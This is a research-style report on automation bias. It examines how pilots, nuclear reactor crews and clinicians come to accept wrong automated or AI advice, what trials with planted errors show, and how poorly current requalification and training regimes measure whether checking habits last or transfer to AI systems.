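An experiment for NASA also found that pilots forget procedures quickly. Performance on a procedural task was unacceptably worse after one month without practice, and more than ten times worse after four. Reviewing checklists and briefings countered most of this loss, but flying skill seemed to need some simulator practice as well. If verification is like a procedure, a short reminder might restore much of it. But the pilots in this experiment did not have to decide whether a procedure was needed, and pilots who rely too much on automation usually go wrong in making that decision.

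It is unclear whether upset-recovery training, on which airlines have spent heavily, works well enough initially to justify studying how long its effects last. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes an FAA study that trained pilots either in an advanced simulator or with Microsoft Flight Simulator on a desktop computer. In three of four test upsets, pilots trained in the advanced simulator lost less altitude and recovered faster. However, their advantage was smaller than the researchers expected, and neither group maintained altitude as well as expected.

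Results from delayed tests are scarce. Knotts, who was president of the training company Calspan, writes that Calspan re-tested forty airline pilots for NASA in 2009 and 2010 to see how often they would need retraining. He gives neither the time since their first course nor their results. He recommends a refresher every three to five years, but Calspan provides the training. The recommendation also concerns recovery from upsets, so an airline could not use it to decide how often pilots should practise noticing a false altimeter reading.

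### Why passing a check does not prove retention

Suppose an airline trains its pilots in March to catch a false altimeter reading, and they all pass their proficiency check in September. Their passing doesn't show that the effects of the training lasted six months, because they might have passed even if they had forgotten it.

The check may not have included a false reading that appeared without warning. The eighteen pilots in the 2013 experiment would have passed any check built from the familiar versions, but those results did not predict how they responded to the unfamiliar ones. Pilots also know when their check is due and can reread the manual the week before, which the NASA experiment suggests is an effective way to restore a faded procedure. The airline would then be measuring their memory after a refresher rather than the memory passengers depend on in the months before one.

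A pass also means only that a pilot met the minimum standard. If her detection of false readings fell from excellent to barely adequate over the summer, the record would show two passes. Any retention test also requires a comparison group, in this case colleagues who missed the March session but took the same check. Without them, the airline could not tell whether the session had made any difference.

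Airlines are well placed to run a better test because they can rarely train all their pilots at once. An airline could randomly assign some pilots to take a new session in March and the rest to take it after their September visit. At the start of the September visit, before any briefing or practice, each pilot would fly an ordinary approach in which the automation acted on a false value. Other approaches would include correct warnings. Instructors would need several versions of the fault because pilots talk to one another. They would record whether and when each pilot checked another source, and grade the recovery separately. A large airline could form groups of several hundred pilots, larger than those in any experiment on automation bias described so far.

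## Simulator training and its results in nuclear control rooms

### A light that showed only the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, in reactor 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room made the valve appear closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The plant had installed the light because the valve had stuck open a year earlier.

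Other readings contradicted the light. The pipe behind the valve was unusually hot, and the pressure had risen in the tank that collected the escaping water. The operators attributed the hot pipe to a small leak they already knew about. This gave them a reason, though a bad one, to discount the evidence, so the accident only loosely fits Jovchevski and colleagues' strong form of automation bias. The operators also didn't know what the light measured. A conceptual course could have taught them this in one sentence, but they would have had to remember it with more than a hundred alarms going off.

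The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. They knew in general that water in the core could reach saturation, the point at which it starts to boil, but they had not been specifically trained in its dangers and did not recognise it when it happened. Human factors specialists working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also examined how far the design of the control room and the emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. Because these may have contributed too, the accident cannot show what better training alone would have achieved.

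A Federal Register notice (1994) describes an amendment that did not take effect until May 1987, eight years after the accident. It required simulator training and simulator operating tests as part of requalification, the continuing training that operators need to keep their licences.

### The two-year cycle

About 3,600 people hold active licences to operate US power reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing* page. US federal regulations (eCFR, Title 10, section 55.59) require each of them to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, followed promptly by the next. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The eCFR's separate rules for advanced reactors keep the 24-month limit.

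The regulation lists events that operators must handle, either at the plant or on a simulator. Some are due every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. Others are due every two years, including a failure of the nuclear instruments and a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the chain reaction. These last two are the closest items on the list to failure exposure. The list does not require the failure to be unannounced or hard to spot, so an instrument that suddenly drops to zero would meet the requirement but hardly test verification.

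Plants can also depart from the list if the NRC approves a programme based on a "systems approach to training" (the eCFR's term). This approach starts with an analysis of the jobs people do and includes revising the training based on how they later perform at work. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar approach to its member states. Each plant therefore largely determines how often its crews practise with misleading indications.

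An instructor could recreate the 1979 fault by making a simulated relief valve stick open while its light showed it as closed. The simulator has to behave like the crew's own plant and have similarly arranged controls, so the crew would look for the readings that contradicted the light where they would find them at work. A supervisor would direct the response from written procedures, while the operators read out values and worked the controls. Afterwards, the instructor would ask who compared the light with the pipe temperature, when, and whether they told the supervisor.

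US plants that follow the standard programme must have supervisors or training staff observe operators systematically, including in simulated emergencies, and give extra training to those who need it. If the crew does well, observers can miss an operator who never looks at the second reading because a colleague always does. In its slides *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the NRC reports that it has better aligned the grading of operating tests with safety significance. That makes sense for a licensing test, but grading by consequences can miss the same habit, because an operator who accepts an indication unchecked does no harm if the indication happens to be right. A plant that wanted to measure automation bias would have to record operators' checks separately.

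### What frequent practice maintains and conceals

Requalification probably helps most with knowledge that fades without practice, such as the procedures that pilots in the 1971 experiment remembered less well after four months without flying. Reactor operators who regularly rehearse emergencies have less time to forget what to do. They must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties.

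Regular shifts are less likely than simulator sessions to maintain the habit of checking, because the readings on a normal shift almost always agree. If operators still check after a year, the effect of their original training may have lasted, or a recent simulator session may have renewed it. Test results from a plant that retrains its crews often don't show which explanation is correct.

Suppose two plants train their crews once a year to catch a false indication. Each session reduces commission errors by 15 percentage points compared with no training, and the benefit then halves at a constant interval:

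benefit after t months = 15 × (1/2)^(t ÷ half-life)

The effect of the training has a half-life of three months at plant A and two years at plant B. Both plants test their crews at the end of the annual session.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at the annual test | 15 points | 15 points |
| Benefit just before the next session | 0.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Average benefit over the year | 5.1 points | 12.7 points |

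The figures are invented, and real forgetting may not follow this curve. In this example, crews at plant B would have about two and a half times as much protection on an average day as crews at plant A. Plant A needs more frequent sessions, but no one could tell this from its test records, which would be identical to plant B's.

Both plants could find out with a randomised test like the one suggested for airlines. A plant introducing a new kind of false-indication scenario could randomly choose which crews practised it early in the two-year programme and which late. An unannounced test midway would then compare trained crews with crews still waiting. Every crew would still finish the programme on time, which matters because deliberately leaving operators untrained for a safety hazard would be hard to justify.

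According to the NRC's *Oversight Program*, inspectors generally review each plant's requalification programme every other year to see whether it meets parts of the systems approach to training. A programme can pass this review even if no one knows how quickly the training's effects would fade if it stopped.

### Experiments with licensed crews

Much of the research on how professional crews work with automation comes from a laboratory in Halden, Norway, which opened in 1983. The Norwegian institute IFE describes three full-scope simulators there, each of which simulates a complete control room and plant. They represent a pressurised water reactor, a Swedish boiling water reactor and an imagined future plant with twelve small reactors. Professional crews run the simulated plant while researchers in a gallery introduce events and evaluate their performance.

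*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation on this research by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), lists experiments going back to 1997 on topics including trust in automation, types of automation, automated procedures and teamwork. These experiments concern the design of the automation and the organisation of the crew, not different ways of training operators to supervise it. Idaho National Laboratory's work with Halden also concerned design, adapting the laboratory's display concepts to modernise US control rooms.

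In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack model, which predicts that the more of a task people hand over to automation, the better they perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. A meta-study had supported the model, but Jamieson and Skraaning considered the evidence weak for complex work. They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off.

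Licensed operators may still be prone to automation bias despite this result. The model's prediction would also fail if crews followed wrong outputs just as often with a little automation as with a lot. The AutoCAMS students, for example, often followed a false diagnosis whether their aid was simple or highly automated. The 2020 experiment also leaves open whether a different kind of training would have helped.

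Its result is more useful as a warning about generalising. Jamieson and Skraaning argue from twenty years of realistic simulator studies that designers need knowledge from complex work and should not rely mainly on models of "questionable predictive value". If a pattern from earlier studies can fail to appear in a realistic control room, the size of a training effect in students may not carry over either.

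The operators in these experiments had colleagues who might catch their errors, but research at Halden gives reason to doubt that colleagues do so dependably. After Three Mile Island, US plants introduced a shift technical advisor, an engineer who gives the crew independent advice in an emergency. Halden researchers observed that the advisor did not work as independently as intended. He had a better overview when he watched the crew on video from another room and did not interact with them. This observation was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an advisor who joins in the crew's work may come to share its mistakes about the plant.

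Bye (2017) reports that researchers at Halden often could not predict whether well-trained crews would complete the required actions in time in difficult scenarios. He rejects the explanation that the crews were unfamiliar with the laboratory, citing a study of licensed operators in their own plant's training simulator. In that study, the operators lost cooling water for important components and had to take over the feedwater by hand, stop the reactor coolant pumps and start another pump. These scenarios were difficult emergencies rather than tests of wrong advice, but the results still show why a crew's performance in routine exercises may be a poor guide to how it will handle a failure it has not practised.

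Instructors also have to prepare operators for more kinds of automation failure than the AutoCAMS researchers tested. The failures listed in slides from the Halden Project (2024) include missing or lost functions, automation that starts or stops when it should not, and a poor division of work and authority between people and machines. If operators learn as narrowly as the AutoCAMS students did, training only on false readings could leave them unprepared for a pump that starts by itself.

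Computerised procedures create another problem. With paper procedures, an operator reads a step such as "check that pressure is stable" and looks at the gauge. Software can read the gauge for her and mark the step as complete, so the check meant to protect her from a wrong output becomes an automated output itself. Qing, Liu and colleagues studied how digital emergency procedures affect operators' mental workload and awareness of the situation in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*. But an operator with a lighter workload may or may not use the spare time to verify what the software reports.

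No published experiment appears to have assigned licensed reactor operators to different kinds of training against automation bias and compared their errors, immediately or months later. One reason is that few crews are available. An analysis in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation compares four crew roles with and without a handheld device, and its statistics imply 36 to 40 operators, or nine or ten crews. If five crews received one kind of training and five another, and three crews in the first group but none in the second followed a false indication, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17, Fisher's exact test).

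The sample sizes calculated earlier for delayed tests look even less practical here. Detecting a benefit half the original size would require about a fifth of all licensed power-reactor operators in the United States, and showing that the benefit had shrunk by half would require about three-quarters of them. The real numbers would be higher because crew members influence one another. A multi-plant study that measured how much operators checked would be more feasible.

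### What student results can stand in for

Without such a study, the AutoCAMS experiments are the nearest substitute. They used faults, alarms and diagnostic aids much like those in a control room, and their findings about narrow learning and inattentive checking probably apply to operators too.

The students' error rates cannot show whether licensed operators would make more errors or fewer. The students had only hours of practice and worked alone, whereas licensed operators have had long training and work in a crew with written procedures. Those differences should help operators catch a false indication. But operators may also have watched an indicator be right for ten years, which no two-hour experiment can reproduce, and it is not clear which influence is stronger.

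The process-control experiments described earlier are least useful for deciding how often to practise, because the longest delay in any of them was one week. A plant can reasonably use their results to decide that its scenarios should include both missed alarms and false diagnoses, but not to choose between practising every six months and every two years.

### AI advisers and the rules for operators

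Developers are now testing AI systems that diagnose faults or recommend procedures to operators. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* describes an experiment with one such system, which identified the right procedure for an abnormal event.

The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had passed a qualification test. They made fewer wrong decisions and had a lower mental workload with the AI decision support system. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) also relays a recommendation to use the system for training operators.

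That recommendation carries a risk because practising only with good advice could discourage trainees from checking it. The description of the experiment mentions no trials with wrong advice, so the results show the benefit of the system but not how people respond when it is wrong. An instructor could reduce this risk by adding a few wrong recommendations to the practice cases and having trainees diagnose some faults without the system.

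Findings about other AI tools may not apply to control rooms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Reactor operators are highly accountable, but emergencies put them under time pressure, which is when they would be most tempted to follow an adviser that quickly names a procedure.

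*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. Neither the main changes it lists nor the NRC's February slides on operator licensing mention AI advisers or training to supervise them. The Halden Project's slides do warn, more generally, that operators' roles will change as plants become more automated, and that how operators interact with the automation may become a safety concern.

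If the final rules let plants choose different intervals between training sessions, the NRC could learn how long the effects of training last by testing crews with a false indication at the start of each session. Plants would need to begin these tests before changing their schedules to have a baseline for comparison.

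## Trials with clinicians who receive wrong advice

Clinicians are easier to study than reactor crews because there are far more of them, and a researcher can present a realistic case on a web form instead of in a full-scope simulator. Researchers have recently run several small trials in which an AI system gives clinicians wrong advice. In two of these trials, all the doctors had already trained in using AI.

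### How researchers plant an error

Researchers start with cases whose correct answer is known, for example from a biopsy or agreement among specialists. They prepare the AI's advice for each case, make some of it wrong on purpose, and record what the participants decide. They don't rely on the AI's own mistakes because those might be rare and would probably occur in the hardest cases, which doctors also get wrong without advice.

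Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, prepared two versions of every case to keep wrong advice from falling mainly on hard cases. ChatGPT drafted 15 reports of breast scans, and two radiologists edited them and agreed on the right answers. One version of each report gave an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the findings, and the other gave an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each of 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) worked through one of two sets, chosen at random. Every case had right advice in one set and wrong advice in the other.

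The apparent harm of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly without an AI, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 10 points compared with no AI, but by 25 points compared with correct advice, because the larger figure includes the 15 points that correct advice would have added.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with none. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

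Asking people to answer first without advice shows who later changes their mind, but it may also make them more inclined to defend their first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) left two weeks between the two answers. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%.

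When answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gives the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its answer. A weight of 0.5 is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short.

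### What experience protects against

In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI that suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast scan looks. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI was right about every case in an initial training set of ten mammograms, so the radiologists had some reason to trust it before it made its first error. The figures by level of experience come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a news report on the experiment by AuntMinnie.

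Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to read children's medical records and decide whether each child had autism. For half of the cases, software suggested a diagnosis and underlined behaviours that fitted the diagnostic criteria.

| Task and clinicians | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
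| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast-scan reports, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Breast-scan reports, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Autism records, trainees | 68.8% | 0% |
| Autism records, fully trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% |

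(The figures for breast-scan reports concern the choice of what to do next, such as a biopsy.)

The zero in the table is weak evidence because it comes from very few decisions. The percentages and the number of participants imply that the clinicians made only ten decisions with wrong advice, apparently including four by trainees. The mammogram figures are more reliable and show that even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI was wrong.

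Wrong advice made almost no difference to the advanced residents. They read written findings, and it is easier to check a risk estimate against those than against a mammogram. They also received wrong advice in about half of their cases, in random order, so they could soon learn to distrust the AI. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 in the right estimates and 1 in the wrong ones. Early-stage residents rated their confidence at 4 for the right estimates and 3 for the wrong ones. They seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but not enough to overrule the AI.

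In other studies, too, more experienced clinicians showed less automation bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports an index of automation bias in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people. The index was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. In a radiology study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the cases with manipulated advice, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. When the AI also showed the reasons for its suggestion, the rate among the least experienced fell to 20.0%.

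None of these researchers could assign experience at random. The advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, but they were also further into their careers and had passed more exams. Most of them had gained their experience by learning to read scans, not by learning about automation bias, and that skill may have let them see that the advice was wrong.

### Twenty hours of AI training

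In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to word requests to them, and how to evaluate their answers critically.

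In a trial run between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual reference material. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

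The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers scored each part without knowing which advice the doctor had received. A doctor could therefore lose points for repeating the AI's faulty evidence even if she rejected its diagnosis.

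| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received unaltered advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss in reasoning score on the cases with planted errors was about 28 points, twice the adjusted figure for all six. About 30% of the participants did not consult ChatGPT, so the errors presumably had a larger effect on those who did.

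These doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. But the trial had no group working without an AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, as in the invented example of the 25-point gap. Doctors working alone would probably not have reached 84.9% either.

The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because the researchers randomised the errors but gave the training to everyone. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points on the same cases, in which case the course halved the damage, or 14, in which case it made no difference. They might even have lost less than 14, if the course made the trained doctors more willing to rely on ChatGPT.

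That last possibility is plausible because a course in AI literacy usually teaches people to use AI as well as to doubt it. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* describes a course for general practitioners and internists on using AI in their work. Afterwards, nearly three times as many of them believed that AI, when used well, was more than 80% accurate at diagnosis and treatment planning. That belief may be correct, but a doctor who thinks more highly of AI has less reason to check it. The study measured competence in working with AI, not resistance to its errors.

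Other studies of trained participants have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 doctors, also trained all of them. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites Waldock and colleagues, who found that medical students identified an AI's errors with 56% accuracy after specific training. That is a poor result, but students without the training could have done worse.

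A researcher could measure the effect of the course by randomly assigning half of the doctors to take it, and then randomly giving half of each group flawed advice:

effect of the course = loss from wrong advice without the course − loss from wrong advice with it

The researcher can roughly estimate how many doctors she needs from the uncertainty in the Pakistani trial. With 88 doctors, 22 in each of the four groups, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a course that reduced the loss by about 11.5 points. Detecting a reduction from 14 points to 7 would take about 240 doctors. To measure retention, she would test another 240 three months later, or more if she expected part of the effect to have faded. This design is far more practical than a trial that records a single error per person, because each doctor contributes scores on six cases.

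### A signal beside each recommendation

The same researchers next tested help at the moment of decision in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could again consult or ignore. This time, both groups of doctors received deliberate errors in three of the cases.

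One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval includes both a trivial benefit and one almost twice the estimate.

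The traffic light could differ from case to case, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's crew experiment, so doctors could see which recommendations most needed checking. But Qazi and colleagues introduced the light and the reminder together, so their trial cannot show that the light was responsible.

The light is itself an automated output, so a doctor may start checking its colour instead of examining the case. A green light beside a wrong recommendation would then make the doctor more likely to accept it. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect because the researchers planted them in ChatGPT's advice. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and rate the answer highly. The trial would need to include such mistakes to show how often this happens.

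Such a signal may be useful at work, but an employer can't judge from its benefit whether doctors retain what they learn. Qazi and colleagues could find out whether it teaches doctors anything by switching it off and retesting them some weeks later.

### Practice with AI in medical education

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, and then worked on a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they could use the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them.

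Of the 185 students in the sample, 65 became more accurate after using the AI and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse said the AI had influenced them more than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

Hayden and colleagues report no control group and no later test. All 26 students who got worse had heard the lecture, but without a group that skipped it, nobody can tell how the lecture affected that number. Students might also have improved because they thought about the case a second time. The exercise shows that a medical school can fit a conceptual course and some practice into its teaching, but it gives no evidence of how well the combination protects students a term later.

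Several groups recommend planting errors in the practice cases. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests simulations with intentionally wrong recommendations, along with habits such as assessing the patient before consulting the AI and pausing when its advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes regular simulator training for clinicians who work with AI, modelled on aviation, where the European Union requires 48 hours every three years. In medicine, eye surgeons practise for certain rare complications, but often only ad hoc.

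These are only proposals. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to practise with deliberately wrong AI advice and retested them weeks or months later.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* shows what such a session could look like. Doctors entered a simulated intensive care unit, where an experimenter played the bedside nurse. They assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by reviewing the data and examining a mannequin. The nurse then asked what fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and others unsafe. The researchers had already tried the cases on other doctors, who agreed with them 93% of the time about which recommendations were safe. An instructor needs to do this too, because a debrief on a "wrong" recommendation will fail if half of the trainees can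 reasonably defend it.

To turn the experiment into training, the instructor might use eight patients and make the AI's recommendations correct for six of them. For one of the other two, the AI would recommend a dangerous dose, and for the other it would fail to mention that the patient was getting worse. Trainees would then practise with both commission and omission errors, which matters if doctors learn as narrowly as the AutoCAMS students did. They would know that the AI could be wrong, but not in which cases. In some cases, the instructor would ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice. In others, she would show the advice from the start, because many ward systems do this and a habit that depends on her asking may not last when she doesn't.

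In the debrief, she would ask which finding contradicted the AI, when the trainee saw it and how he interpreted it at the time, because he may have looked at it without taking it in, as some AutoCAMS students did. She would also review any sound AI recommendations he rejected, since the aim is appropriate reliance.

*From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to review notes written by AI, also suggests having trainees rate how thoroughly they caught the errors before showing them how many they actually caught. A trainee who was sure he had found everything but missed half would learn about the limits of his own checking as well as those of the software. In simulated patient handoffs studied by Jalilian and colleagues (2026), real flaws in the AI's output led participants to discuss automation complacency.

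### Checking without the skill to judge

The AutoCAMS students had learned in a few hours what their readings meant, but a doctor who checks an AI's assessment of a mammogram has to read the mammogram herself. The early-stage residents gave malignant cases the right BI-RADS rating only 44% of the time even when the advice was correct, so telling them to verify more often would not have helped much.

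Some of the errors counted in these trials may come from ignorance rather than bias. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition requires that contrary evidence be available, and a scan hardly counts as available evidence for a resident who cannot yet interpret it.

More checking can even do harm. In an invented example, an AI gives a doctor 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. She follows the AI unless she checks a recommendation, in which case she follows her own judgment, even if it disagrees with the AI.

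| Her own accuracy | Share she checks | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 25.5 | 9.5 | 35 |
| 98% | 90% | 5.9 | 17.1 | 23 |
| 80% | 50% | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| 80% | 90% | 14 | 171 | 185 |

More checking prevents commission errors at both levels of skill. But the less skilled doctor makes more errors in total, because she now overrules the AI in many cases where it was right. In this simple model, checking reduces total errors only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI. Real doctors can do better than the model by overruling the AI only when the evidence is clear, but recognising clear evidence also takes skill.

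Doctors also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A course that only made such doctors more sceptical of advice could do patients more harm than good.

Working with AI may also weaken the skill people need to check its output. In a study published in August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI, as The Decoder reports. Some took place before the centres introduced an AI system to help find polyps, and others after its use had become routine. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one of these precancerous growths, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network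 gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed in other ways, and the doctors may have given those examinations less attention without having lost any skill. The study covered only one AI system. It provides reasonable evidence that experienced doctors' performance without AI can decline, but its evidence about the cause is weak.

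If the decline is real, it matters most for omission errors. A doctor supervising a polyp detector can easily check the spots it highlights, but to catch a polyp it missed, she has to search the rest of the image without its help, which is the skill the study measured. If that skill has declined, she could remember everything from a course on automation bias, search the whole image as the course taught her, and still overlook the polyp.

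*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that an experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of practice, while a resident may base his own thinking on it. Trainees who do this could become good at approving treatment plans without ever learning to make them.

A system's design may determine whether its users lose or gain skill. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes in their work. Over the study, the share of visits that started with a mistake serious enough for a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from the alerts, perhaps because they had to make a decision before the tool commented on it.

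However, AI Consult's output determined what counted as a mistake, so clinicians may have become better at medicine or only better at meeting the software's criteria. They could also have learned the AI's errors. Using human judges would not have easily resolved this, because when two of them looked for mistakes, their agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Tests of whether clinicians' training has lasted should therefore include some cases without AI. If trained doctors follow more wrong advice after six months but diagnose the unaided cases as well as before, they have probably stopped checking the advice, and a short refresher might be enough. If their unaided diagnoses have also got worse, they need practice in diagnosis, which another lecture on automation bias would not provide.

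## Whether the training carries over to supervising AI systems

Suppose a clinician still checks an AI system carefully six months after her training, and then her hospital replaces the system. The effect of her training now has to transfer as well as last. How far it must transfer depends on what has changed, as the operator in the pump example might find after her simulator course:

| What is new | What the operator faces |
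|---|---|
| The case | The same software names the wrong pump again, with different readings |
| The type of failure | The software misses a failing pump, whereas in training it only gave wrong diagnoses |
| The system | Another supplier's software monitors the same pumps |
| The domain | She changes jobs and checks an AI system's assessments of insurance claims |
| The kind of supervision | She oversees an AI agent, a system that acts by itself, as it orders parts, reschedules repairs and changes settings |

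The evidence that training carries over is best for new cases of a type of failure seen in training. In AutoCAMS experiments, students who had experienced one false diagnosis kept checking later diagnoses more thoroughly, though they did not clearly make fewer errors. The evidence for new types of failure is mostly discouraging, since students in the same experiments became more careful only about the function that had failed in training.

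No experiment described so far trained people on one automated aid and tested them on another. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments and describes one by Duan and colleagues in which the 45 participants tended to carry trust they had learned with one AI over to others, which people rarely do with human colleagues. Distrust learned in a simulator might carry over in the same way, but so might the trust an operator builds over years with a reliable aid.

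For a new domain, the closest evidence is the modest effect of the missing-neighbour game on the motor-racing decision, which did not involve automation.

### What the training relies on

Transfer to a language model is harder to predict than transfer between two alarm systems, because the model may lack features that the training relied on.

| Training relies on | Conventional diagnostic aid | Language-model system |
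|---|---|---|
| Known types of failure | It misses a fault or names the wrong one, and a trainer can stage both | Errors vary with the topic, the wording of the request and the model |
| Independent readings | Gauges or test results are usually at hand | There may be a source document, or nothing |
| Stable reliability | The same version may run for years | The supplier may replace the model, and accuracy differs between tasks |
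| Prompt feedback | A wrong repair soon fails | An error in a summary or forecast may surface months later or never |

Some AI systems can be easier to check than some conventional aids. A language model that only retrieves passages from a plant's manuals is easy to check, while a radiologist may wait a year to learn that a conventional aid missed a tumour.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured how much failure types differ between language models. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, then calculated two figures for each skill:

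coverage = the model's errors on problems of this kind ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on problems of this kind ÷ right answers on them

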